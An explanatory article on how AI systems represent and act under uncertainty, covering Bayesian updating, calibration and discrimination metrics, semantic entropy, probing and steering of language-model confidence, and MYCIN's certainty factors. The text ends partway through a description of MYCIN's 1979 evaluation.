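# How AI systems represent and act under uncertainty without formal probability

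## What it means to handle uncertainty without formal probability

A person or machine faces uncertainty when it has to predict, judge or choose without all the facts. The standard mathematical treatment is probability theory, which represents beliefs as numbers between 0 and 1 and updates them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems handle uncertainty without having this method built in. They range from MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, to the language-model agents of 2026, which carry out tasks by generating text and must decide when to gather more information and when to act.

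### Bayes' rule and expected value

A drawer holds five coins. Four are fair, and the fifth is bent so that it lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, cannot tell which kind it is, tosses it three times and gets three heads. How likely is the coin to be the bent one?

Under Bayes' rule, each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the tosses. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses if that hypothesis is true, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 for the bent one. To get the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the tosses, we multiply its prior by its likelihood and divide by the sum of these products across all hypotheses, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

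| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1000 | 0.407 |
| Bent | 0.2 | 0.729 | 0.1458 | 0.593 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.2458 | 1 |

The drawer is a simplified version of one that *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) uses to teach the rule. The paper describes the posterior as the outcome of a tug-of-war. Here the prior favors a fair coin by four to one, but the three heads favor the bent coin by nearly six to one, so the bent coin ends up slightly more likely. Updating after every toss gives the same result, because each posterior serves as the prior for the next toss. The probability of "bent" rises from 20% to 31%, 45% and then 59%.

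Suppose a ticket costs $70 and pays $100 if the next toss is heads. The chance of heads, averaged over the two kinds of coin, is 0.407 × 0.5 + 0.593 × 0.9, or about 73.7%. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the ticket is worth about $73.70 and the buyer should buy it. After only two heads, the ticket was worth $67.90, so the buyer should not have bought it.

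Formal probability means numbers that are explicitly stated and manipulated as probabilities, obey the probability axioms, and are updated by Bayes' rule. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that the probabilities of a full set of exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and that the probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. One classic argument for them uses betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation. That person would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false, and so would spend $105 to collect exactly $100 either way.

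### Three senses of the phrase

"Without formal probability" can apply to a system's designers, its components or its training feedback. The designers may have no probabilistic model of the task, which would specify the possible states of the world, a prior over them and the likelihood of each observation. Nobody has such a model for everything people ask a chatbot. The system may have no component that stores probabilities or updates them by an explicit rule, such as multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Or the training feedback may give the right answer for each example without saying how likely that answer was.

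The Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, is formal in all these respects. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) describes the steps. The designers write one equation for how the tracked state changes and another for how a measurement depends on it, and add normally distributed noise of a stated size to both. The filter stores its best estimate and the variance of that estimate's error. At each step it projects both forward in time, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the gap between the measurement and the prediction. For a single quantity measured directly, that fraction is P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement noise.

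Welch and Bishop's example is a constant voltage, read with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 volts, so the noise variance R is 0.01. Suppose the current estimate is 5.0 volts with a variance of 0.03, and the meter reads 5.2. The estimate moves 0.03 / 0.04, or three quarters, of the way to the reading, which makes it 5.15 volts, and its variance falls to 0.0075. If the noise is normal and the equations are right, the estimate and its variance are the mean and variance of the exact posterior. A Bayesian network belongs in the same class. It links variables such as diseases and symptoms by arrows, with explicit conditional probabilities attached, and computes the probability of each disease from the symptoms.

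Even here, formality is partly a matter of degree. Engineers can usually measure the measurement noise, R, beforehand, but the process noise is harder to observe, and Welch and Bishop report that tuning both often improves performance. For nonlinear processes, engineers use an extended version of the filter that only approximates Bayes' rule.

A system can lack formal probability in one sense and have it in another. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained a generic neural network to do the task of a Kalman filter. The network contained no update equations, and its only feedback was the true value of the quantity it had to estimate. But the researchers used a complete probabilistic theory of the task to compute the best possible answers for comparison. Some earlier networks of this type also had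 formal probability in their feedback, because they learned from large amounts of explicitly probabilistic data. A chatbot answering questions about history is further from the Kalman filter than any of these networks, since nobody can compute the ideal answer to compare with its own.

### Chance, missing information and limited computation

A probability of 50% can describe different kinds of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both. A dictionary would resolve their uncertainty about the word, which means head, but not about the toss. Uncertainty that comes from chance is called "aleatoric", and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called "epistemic".

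The source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can decline to answer, ask a question or collect more data, because collecting data is worthwhile only if it would reduce the uncertainty. If the system must answer at once, the source may make no difference. A single probability does not indicate the source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow the example of a weather forecaster who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a tentative guess based on very little data.

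Many researchers equate epistemic uncertainty with whatever more data would remove, but whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which evidence is available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves call the notion of "reducible" blurry. Two classes of objects may overlap when a learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it measures two, so what looked like chance was a missing measurement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the equation also fails in the other direction. In its construction, a hidden yes-or-no fact determines the answer, but the ordinary training data carry no information about that fact. No amount of such data helps, but one observation of a different kind removes the uncertainty entirely. Similarly, a learner cannot find out what the Swahili word "kichwa" means from text that contains no Swahili, however much it reads.

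Usage also varies. In machine learning, "epistemic" usually refers to uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) points out. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for dropping the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. That may be better for designing methods, but the plain words "chance" and "missing information" are still useful for describing why a system is uncertain.

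Uncertainty can also come from not having done a calculation, even when no chance is involved and no observation is missing. This is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. The definition of pi fixes the digit, and most people are unsure only because they haven't calculated it.

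Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a claim that calculation alone can settle. If one claim implies another, the axioms require the implied claim to be at least as probable. Suppose that a digit of pi nobody has calculated is in fact a 7. In formal logic every statement then implies that it is a 7, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms describe a reasoner who has already finished every possible calculation, which no working mathematician has. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that when the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Zhang's proof contained no new observation of the physical world, and Bayes' theorem gave them no way to work out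 how far their confidence should rise.

The distinction between chance and limited computation also depends on the observer. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an observer without the seed cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness within any feasible computing time. The paper also raises a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules and self-play, without human games. Classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since the games' rules and its training procedure are short to write down. Yet it reached superhuman strength, which is hard to explain unless computation can itself supply something worth learning.

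### Neural networks and transformers

Nearly all recent AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing negative values with zero. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are called its activations. Because the weights normally stay fixed after training while the activations vary with the input, any internal record of how uncertain a particular case is must be in the activations.

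Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the designers collect inputs paired with right answers and choose a loss, a formula that scores how far an output is from the right answer. A program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. The weights that do best on the examples may not be the ones that do best on new cases, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this discrepancy as another source of uncertainty about any prediction.

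The loss can introduce probability even when the feedback contains only correct answers. A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. If seven in ten inputs of a certain kind are cats, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, even though no example was labeled with that number. Squared error instead pushes the output toward the average of the possible answers. Orhan and Ma note that this by itself does not guarantee that the network keeps any information about the spread of those answers.

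These facts apply to ideal training, and real networks can fall far short of this ideal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

The transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network's layers then add to a running total called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream at each token's position and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between positions, so that the numbers at the word "it" can include something about the noun that "it" refers to. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers,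 process each position separately. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold a lot of information that never appears in the output.

A final step converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. These numbers obey the axioms of probability, but they are probabilities of tokens. A model that gives "Paris" a 90% probability as the next token does not thereby assign 90% to any claim about France, because the same claim could begin with a different word.

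### Behavior, representation and history

For any system that handles uncertainty without formal probability, we can ask whether it behaves well under uncertainty, whether it represents its own uncertainty in a usable form, and whether the working system or the theory that explains it came first.

Good behavior is not enough to show that a system represents uncertainty. A player at the coin drawer who follows the rule "buy the ticket after three heads" does exactly as well as a Bayesian while the price is $70. At $75, the player following the rule still buys and loses $1.27 a ticket on average, while a player who has the 73.7% figure declines. Observers who watched only the $70 games could not tell the two players apart. They would have to change the game, compare stated confidence with results (calibration), or examine the system's internals. For a neural network, that last option means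 training a small model, called a probe, to read the probability from the activations. A system can also represent uncertainty without using it. A network's activations might distinguish shaky answers from solid ones while its output presents both with the same confidence.

Whether the theory or the working system comes first bears on a dispute about how to build reliable AI. *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conceded that neural-network researchers could probably have gone quite far with no formal understanding of probability, but predicted that they would then struggle to design highly reliable systems. Dates alone can't settle which came first, because "the theory" can mean a theory of the task or an account of how the trained network solves it. Orhan and Ma had a theory of the task before they trained any networks, but they had to find out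 afterward how the trained networks arrived at their answers.

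## How uncertainty is measured in outputs, actions and internal states

Researchers study how a system handles uncertainty by examining the confidence it attaches to its answers, the choices it makes, and its activations. Each has its own measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It gives 60% confidence to the other 100, and 60 of those are right.

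A system is calibrated if the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write this condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the system's confidence on input X, and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left side is the average of Y over all inputs with the same confidence. A system can meet this condition at 60% confidence and still be overconfident at 90%, where fewer than 90% of its answers are right.

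A reliability diagram plots this, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the fraction of right answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7).

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. We sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n answers:

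ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the example this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence p directly with its outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 200 answers is 0.245, and lower is better. Log loss averages the negative logarithm that networks commonly minimize in training:

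Log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The system's log loss here is 0.719. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693, so the system does slightly better on the Brier score and worse on log loss. The difference comes from the 30 wrong answers given at 90%, each of which has a log loss of 2.30. A false claim at 100% makes the log loss infinite, while the Brier score can never exceed 1.

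Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. None of these numbers measures it separately from other properties, so the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 on average when confidence is assigned at random, and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, and 4,500 are ties, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or 0.555.

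The table compares the system with a forecaster who always gives 65%, and with a corrected version of the system that gives 70% wherever the original gave 90%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system (90% and 60%) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| Corrected system (70% and 60%) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |

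The constant forecaster has perfect calibration and beats the original system on both the Brier score and log loss, yet it uses only the overall success rate and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration alone therefore does not show that a system can identify which of its answers to trust. High discrimination, in turn, does not guarantee good calibration. A system that gave 51% to every right answer and 49% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.49. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of the 146 that tried to predict whether answers were correct, 81 reported only measures of ranking such as AUROC, which cannot show whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

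The corrected system also shows that calibration can improve without new knowledge. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026) made this kind of correction for OpenAI's GPT-4o by temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the output probabilities by a constant. The best constant was 4.1, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. With two answer options, this rescaling cannot change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stays the same.

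*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that scores like the Brier score can be split into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which is what remains after perfect recalibration. The original system's score of 0.245 consists of 0.02 for calibration and 0.225 for refinement, while the constant forecaster's score consists of 0 for calibration and 0.2275 for refinement. The original system's lower refinement part shows that its forecasts contain slightly more information about the individual questions, but its overconfidence makes its total score worse.

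### Problems with calibration error

The example used only two confidence levels, so each could have its own bin. A real system may report a value such as 81.3% only once, which is too few times to measure how often claims at that confidence are true. Bins pool nearby values, but errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half of a system's answers carry 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, while the other half carry 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time. With a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, the ECE is 0.08.

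Very narrow bins create the reverse problem, making a calibrated system look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system reports about 70% confidence every time and each bin holds one answer, the gap is 0.3 for a right answer and 0.7 for a wrong one, so the ECE averages 0.42. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses the number of bins with a method called ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

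No such rule can solve the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber study squared calibration error, the average of the squared gaps, for a system whose confidences fill some interval around a value c. They show that for any method of estimating this error from data, there is some pattern of outcomes for which the estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average. At c = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, and collecting more data does not shrink it.

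Their alternative, rankECE, does not use bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's error (outcome minus confidence) by its neighbor's, and averages the products. For a calibrated system, the products average zero. If answers near 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the errors average −0.2 and the products average 0.04, the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The method relies on neighbors having similar gaps. If overconfidence and underconfidence alternate rapidly along the confidence scale, rankECE can be close to zero while the true calibration error is large.

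The Brier score as a whole needs no bins, but its calibration part is the same squared calibration error, so estimating that part separately runs into the difficulty that Chatterjee and Barber describe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* nevertheless recommends the calibration part as a "binning-free" replacement for ECE.

### Why the scoring formulas also train networks

Another weakness of ECE is that a forecaster can bring it to zero by always quoting the overall success rate. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probabilities it believes. Many natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

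The Brier score and log loss are both proper. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster says q. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss is again lowest at q = p. The squared-error argument extends to guesses about any quantity Y. The expected squared error of a guess g is the variance of Y plus (g − mean of Y)², so the best guess is the mean.

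The relevant probability or mean is the one given everything the forecaster has seen. If a hidden fact affects the outcome, such as which coin came out of the drawer, the best forecast averages over that fact. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state this as a theorem about log loss. Each training task has a hidden setting θ drawn from a prior, and a model sees some examples c from the task and must predict the answer y to a new input x. The model with the lowest average loss is

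q(y | x, c) = Σ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | c)

where the sum, or an integral if θ is continuous, runs over the possible settings, and p(θ | c) is the posterior from Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior predictive, the probabilities of the next observation averaged over everything still uncertain.

A network could be trained on millions of games with the coin drawer to predict the fourth toss in each game, given the first three. Among the games that open with three heads, 73.7% continue with another head, so the network minimizes log loss by outputting 73.7% for those games. Bayes' rule gave the same answer, but the training data contained no prior, no likelihood and no record of which coin was in play. If the network instead has to predict the coin's rate of heads, which is either 0.5 or 0.9, it minimizes squared error by outputting the posterior mean. This is again 0.737, although no coin in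 the drawer has that rate, and the output does not show the spread between 0.5 and 0.9.

The same formulas can therefore be used to score forecasters and as losses to train networks, which is how a loss can introduce probability into a system. But the theorem describes the best possible function, and training may not find it. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for unlimited data and capacity, and stress that it does not establish whether a particular architecture can represent or learn that function. A large network with limited data can memorize its training labels. If every training input occurs only once, the network can bring the loss to zero by assigning probability 1 to each recorded label, however uncertain those labels were. A small network may lack the capacity to compute the best function.

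Even an ideal network gives the correct probabilities only for the mix of cases it trained on. If someone refills the drawer with four bent coins and one fair one, the correct probability of another head after three heads is 88.4%, but a network with fixed weights still outputs 73.7%.

### Measuring uncertainty in free text by sampling

Calibration and AUROC need a confidence for each answer. The probability a language model gives to an exact sentence is a poor measure of that confidence, because the model divides its probability among many sentences with the same meaning. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, with different wording each time, and six answers mean Canberra while four mean Sydney. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how widely a distribution spreads. The entropy over wordings is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and would be the same if all ten answers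 meant Canberra. The entropy over meanings is 0.97 bits, and would be zero if all ten answers agreed.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this second number in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They test for implication with a separate language model or a smaller specialized model. They then compute semantic entropy, which is the entropy over the groups, weighting each group by either the model's probabilities or its share of the samples. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

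Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name different mutations of a protein in different samples. But if a model has learned a common misconception, it repeats the same wrong answer and the entropy is low. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58.

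Entropy can be high even when a model is not ignorant, because some questions have many right answers. A request to name any prime number is one example. Errors in grouping sampled answers by meaning can also mislead. In one case from Farquhar and colleagues, the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation because some samples gave a full date and others only the year.

Ten samples may also miss some possible meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the count-based version underestimates entropy at typical sample sizes. They correct for this with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. If n samples contain k meanings, and f of those occur only once, the estimated total is kn / (n − f). For example, if ten samples contain four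 meanings, two of which occur only once, the estimated total is five, so one meaning is probably missing.

The sampling procedure affects measured uncertainty. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen 0.5B, that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for an entropy of 1.922 bits. The paper concludes that the model was confident about its token but not about its answer. However, the answer was a single letter, and repeated draws from a distribution concentrated on D would give D each time. The two figures presumably come from different sampling settings or prompts, so they do not show that a model can be confident about its token but unsure of its answer.

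### Regret and the value of information

Many systems state no confidence and only act. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best available choice. Over a series of choices, it is the sum of the differences between the average reward of the best option and that of the option chosen:

Regret = Σ (average reward of best option − average reward of chosen option)

If one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls and another on 40%, a player who spends 30 of 100 pulls on the worse machine has an expected regret of $6. An evaluator who knows the true payoffs can compute that regret without knowing the player's beliefs.

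The value of information is the amount by which a decision improves, on average, if the agent learns something first. After three heads from the drawer's coin, buying the $100 ticket for $70 has an expected profit of $3.73. A buyer who first learned which coin it was would buy only if it was bent, making $20 in 59.3% of cases, or $11.86 on average. Knowing the coin is therefore worth $8.14. Seeing one more toss before deciding is worth only $2.88, because a tail would prevent a bad purchase but a head would change nothing. If the ticket cost $40, the buyer should buy it whichever coin it was, so the information would be worth nothing even though the uncertainty about the coin would be the same.

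Regret can come from ignorance or from acting against one's own beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It divides an action's expected regret, relative to someone who knows the true state, into the value of perfect information and a "belief–action gap", the expected value lost relative to the best action under the agent's own beliefs. A player who refuses the $70 ticket has an expected regret of $11.86, of which $8.14 comes from not knowing the coin and $3.73 from refusing a ticket that looked worth buying (the parts add up to a cent more because of rounding).

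Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. The belief–action gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in text. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. By these estimates, reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. The estimates are rough because the researchers inferred the beliefs from activations and the values from the model's own moves. After reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 45.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

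### Probes and three tests of representation

The grid experiment used probes to measure beliefs. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. To look for uncertainty, researchers record the activations as a model answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, fit the weights to predict the labels, and test the probe on new questions.

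If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about uncertainty. Liang and colleagues measured how much activations add to what can be observed from outside the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a predictor that used only the meanings of sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding residual stream activations raised it to 0.908. The gain from activations was largest for confident but wrong answers. *The Confidence Manifold* reports similar evidence, with probes reaching between 0.77 and 0.92 on the misconceptions that semantic entropy mostly missed.

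The standard objection to this evidence is that a probe may find information that the system never uses. Activations also reflect a question's topic, length and wording. If questions about minor awards are usually hard, a probe can predict errors well by learning to recognize minor awards, even if nothing in the network represents such questions as uncertain. Okcu and colleagues note that decoding shows that information is available, but not that it plays a role in behavior.

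A stronger test is to change the representation and see whether behavior changes too. Kumaran and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using four-option factual questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. They averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 on which it was not. They then added this difference to the residual stream, or subtracted it, while the model was given 500 other questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

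The experiment shows that the direction controls whether the model answers, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers ranked questions by the probability of the model's best answer minus the probability of the option to decline, so the direction may partly encode a tendency to decline. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to answering. But the model declines exactly when that option has the highest probability, so this shift is close to being the effect it is supposed to explain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison in a later model, Gemma 4 31B. It isolated a direction for the model's stated confidence and removed the part shared with confidence computed from its output probabilities. Pushing the model toward low confidence along the remaining direction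 still made it decline more often, while pushing it toward high confidence had a smaller effect.

Okcu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their grid. Before the model reasoned, probes read with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, but editing highly readable activations during reasoning had little effect on its moves. Transplanting the written reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect. A failed edit does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, because a network may keep copies elsewhere. Liang and colleagues found such overlap in one part of the activations, which predicted correctness well on its own but added almost nothing when combined with the rest.

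The most demanding of the three tests is whether the representation still works when the situation changes. A signal can pass the first two and still be a cue that happens to accompany uncertainty in one set of questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on some question sets and tested it on others, and its performance dropped. Liang and colleagues likewise list poor generalization as a known weakness of probes trained on labeled answers. The probe itself may cause such a drop, so researchers also need to change the situation for the system being studied. In the coin game, for example, raising the ticket price from $70 to $75 revealed which player was using a fixed rule.

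Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Whether the models declined depended on both the threshold and their confidence measured earlier, when declining was not an option. A fixed habit of declining certain kinds of questions would not produce that pattern. But the result for Gemma 3 27B depended on the wording. With the instructions that worked for the other models, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instructions and used the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%.

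## The medical program MYCIN and its certainty factors

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. Edward Shortliffe wrote it at Stanford University in the 1970s as his doctoral project, under Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others. MYCIN often had to recommend drugs before a laboratory had identified the organism. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, eventually about 500 of them, which its builders wrote with infectious disease specialists. A rule might conclude that an organism is *Staphylococcus* if it grows in clumps and is gram-positive, meaning it retains a standard laboratory stain.

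Such conclusions were often uncertain. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that the specialists used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The program needed a way to record how strongly each rule supported its conclusion, and to combine the support from rules about the same organism.

### Why the builders rejected probability

MYCIN's builders first planned to attach probabilities to the rules and combine them by Bayes' rule. Without simplifying assumptions, this requires the probability of every combination of findings under every disease, and 20 yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations. Other medical programs of the time used a method now called naive Bayes, which treats findings as independent of each other among patients with the same disease. With this assumption, 20 findings need only 20 probabilities per disease,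 but a hundred diseases would still require 2,000, and the assumption is often false.

Few hospitals had the data to estimate so many numbers, so experts would have had to supply them. Adams (1976) remarks in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that most physicians were not used to thinking about evidence in terms of probability ratios. They were more willing to decide whether a finding counted for or against a disease and then rate its strength from 0 to 10.

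### How certainty factors work

Shortliffe and Buchanan published their alternative in 1975. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the measure of belief (MB) is the share of existing doubt about h that e removes, and the measure of disbelief (MD) is the share of existing belief in h that e removes.

MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), if e makes h more likely, and otherwise 0

MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h), if e makes h less likely, and otherwise 0

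The certainty factor (CF) is the measure of belief (MB) minus the measure of disbelief (MD). It runs from −1, if the evidence disproves the hypothesis, to 1, if the evidence proves it. It describes a change in belief, so a factor of 0.6 does not mean that the hypothesis is 60% likely. The formulas use probabilities, but the experts generally gave a certainty factor directly when asked questions such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis.

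When two rules support the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines their factors as follows:

Combined CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

If two rules support the same hypothesis with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. Suppose the hypothesis starts at a probability of 20%, which leaves 80% doubt. The first rule removes 60% of that doubt, raising the probability to 68%, and the second removes half of what is left, raising it to 84%. Together they remove 80% of the original doubt, which matches the combined factor of 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference.

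If the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for another, MYCIN multiplies their factors. If a rule has several conditions, MYCIN uses the lowest factor among them for the whole set. It also ignores a condition whose factor does not exceed 0.2, so it avoids asking the physician questions that could hardly affect the result.

The combining rule goes wrong when two rules rest on the same evidence. David Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of news reports about the Chernobyl disaster. Suppose a radio report supports the claim that thousands have died with a factor of 0.6, and a newspaper report supports it with 0.5. The combined factor is 0.8. If both reporters relied on the same telephone interview, the second report adds almost nothing and the factor should stay near 0.6, but the formula cannot account for this.

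Many weak rules can also add up too quickly. Ten rules with a factor of 0.1 each give 0.65. The first version also had trouble with conflicting evidence, because it totaled the evidence on each side separately and then subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring belief to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that this occasionally led to wrong conclusions. In about 1977 their colleague Bill van Melle changed the rule for factors of opposite sign to (CF1 + CF2) / (1 − the smaller of their absolute values), which gives more than 0.99 in the same case.

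### Tests of MYCIN's advice

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one prescriber was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

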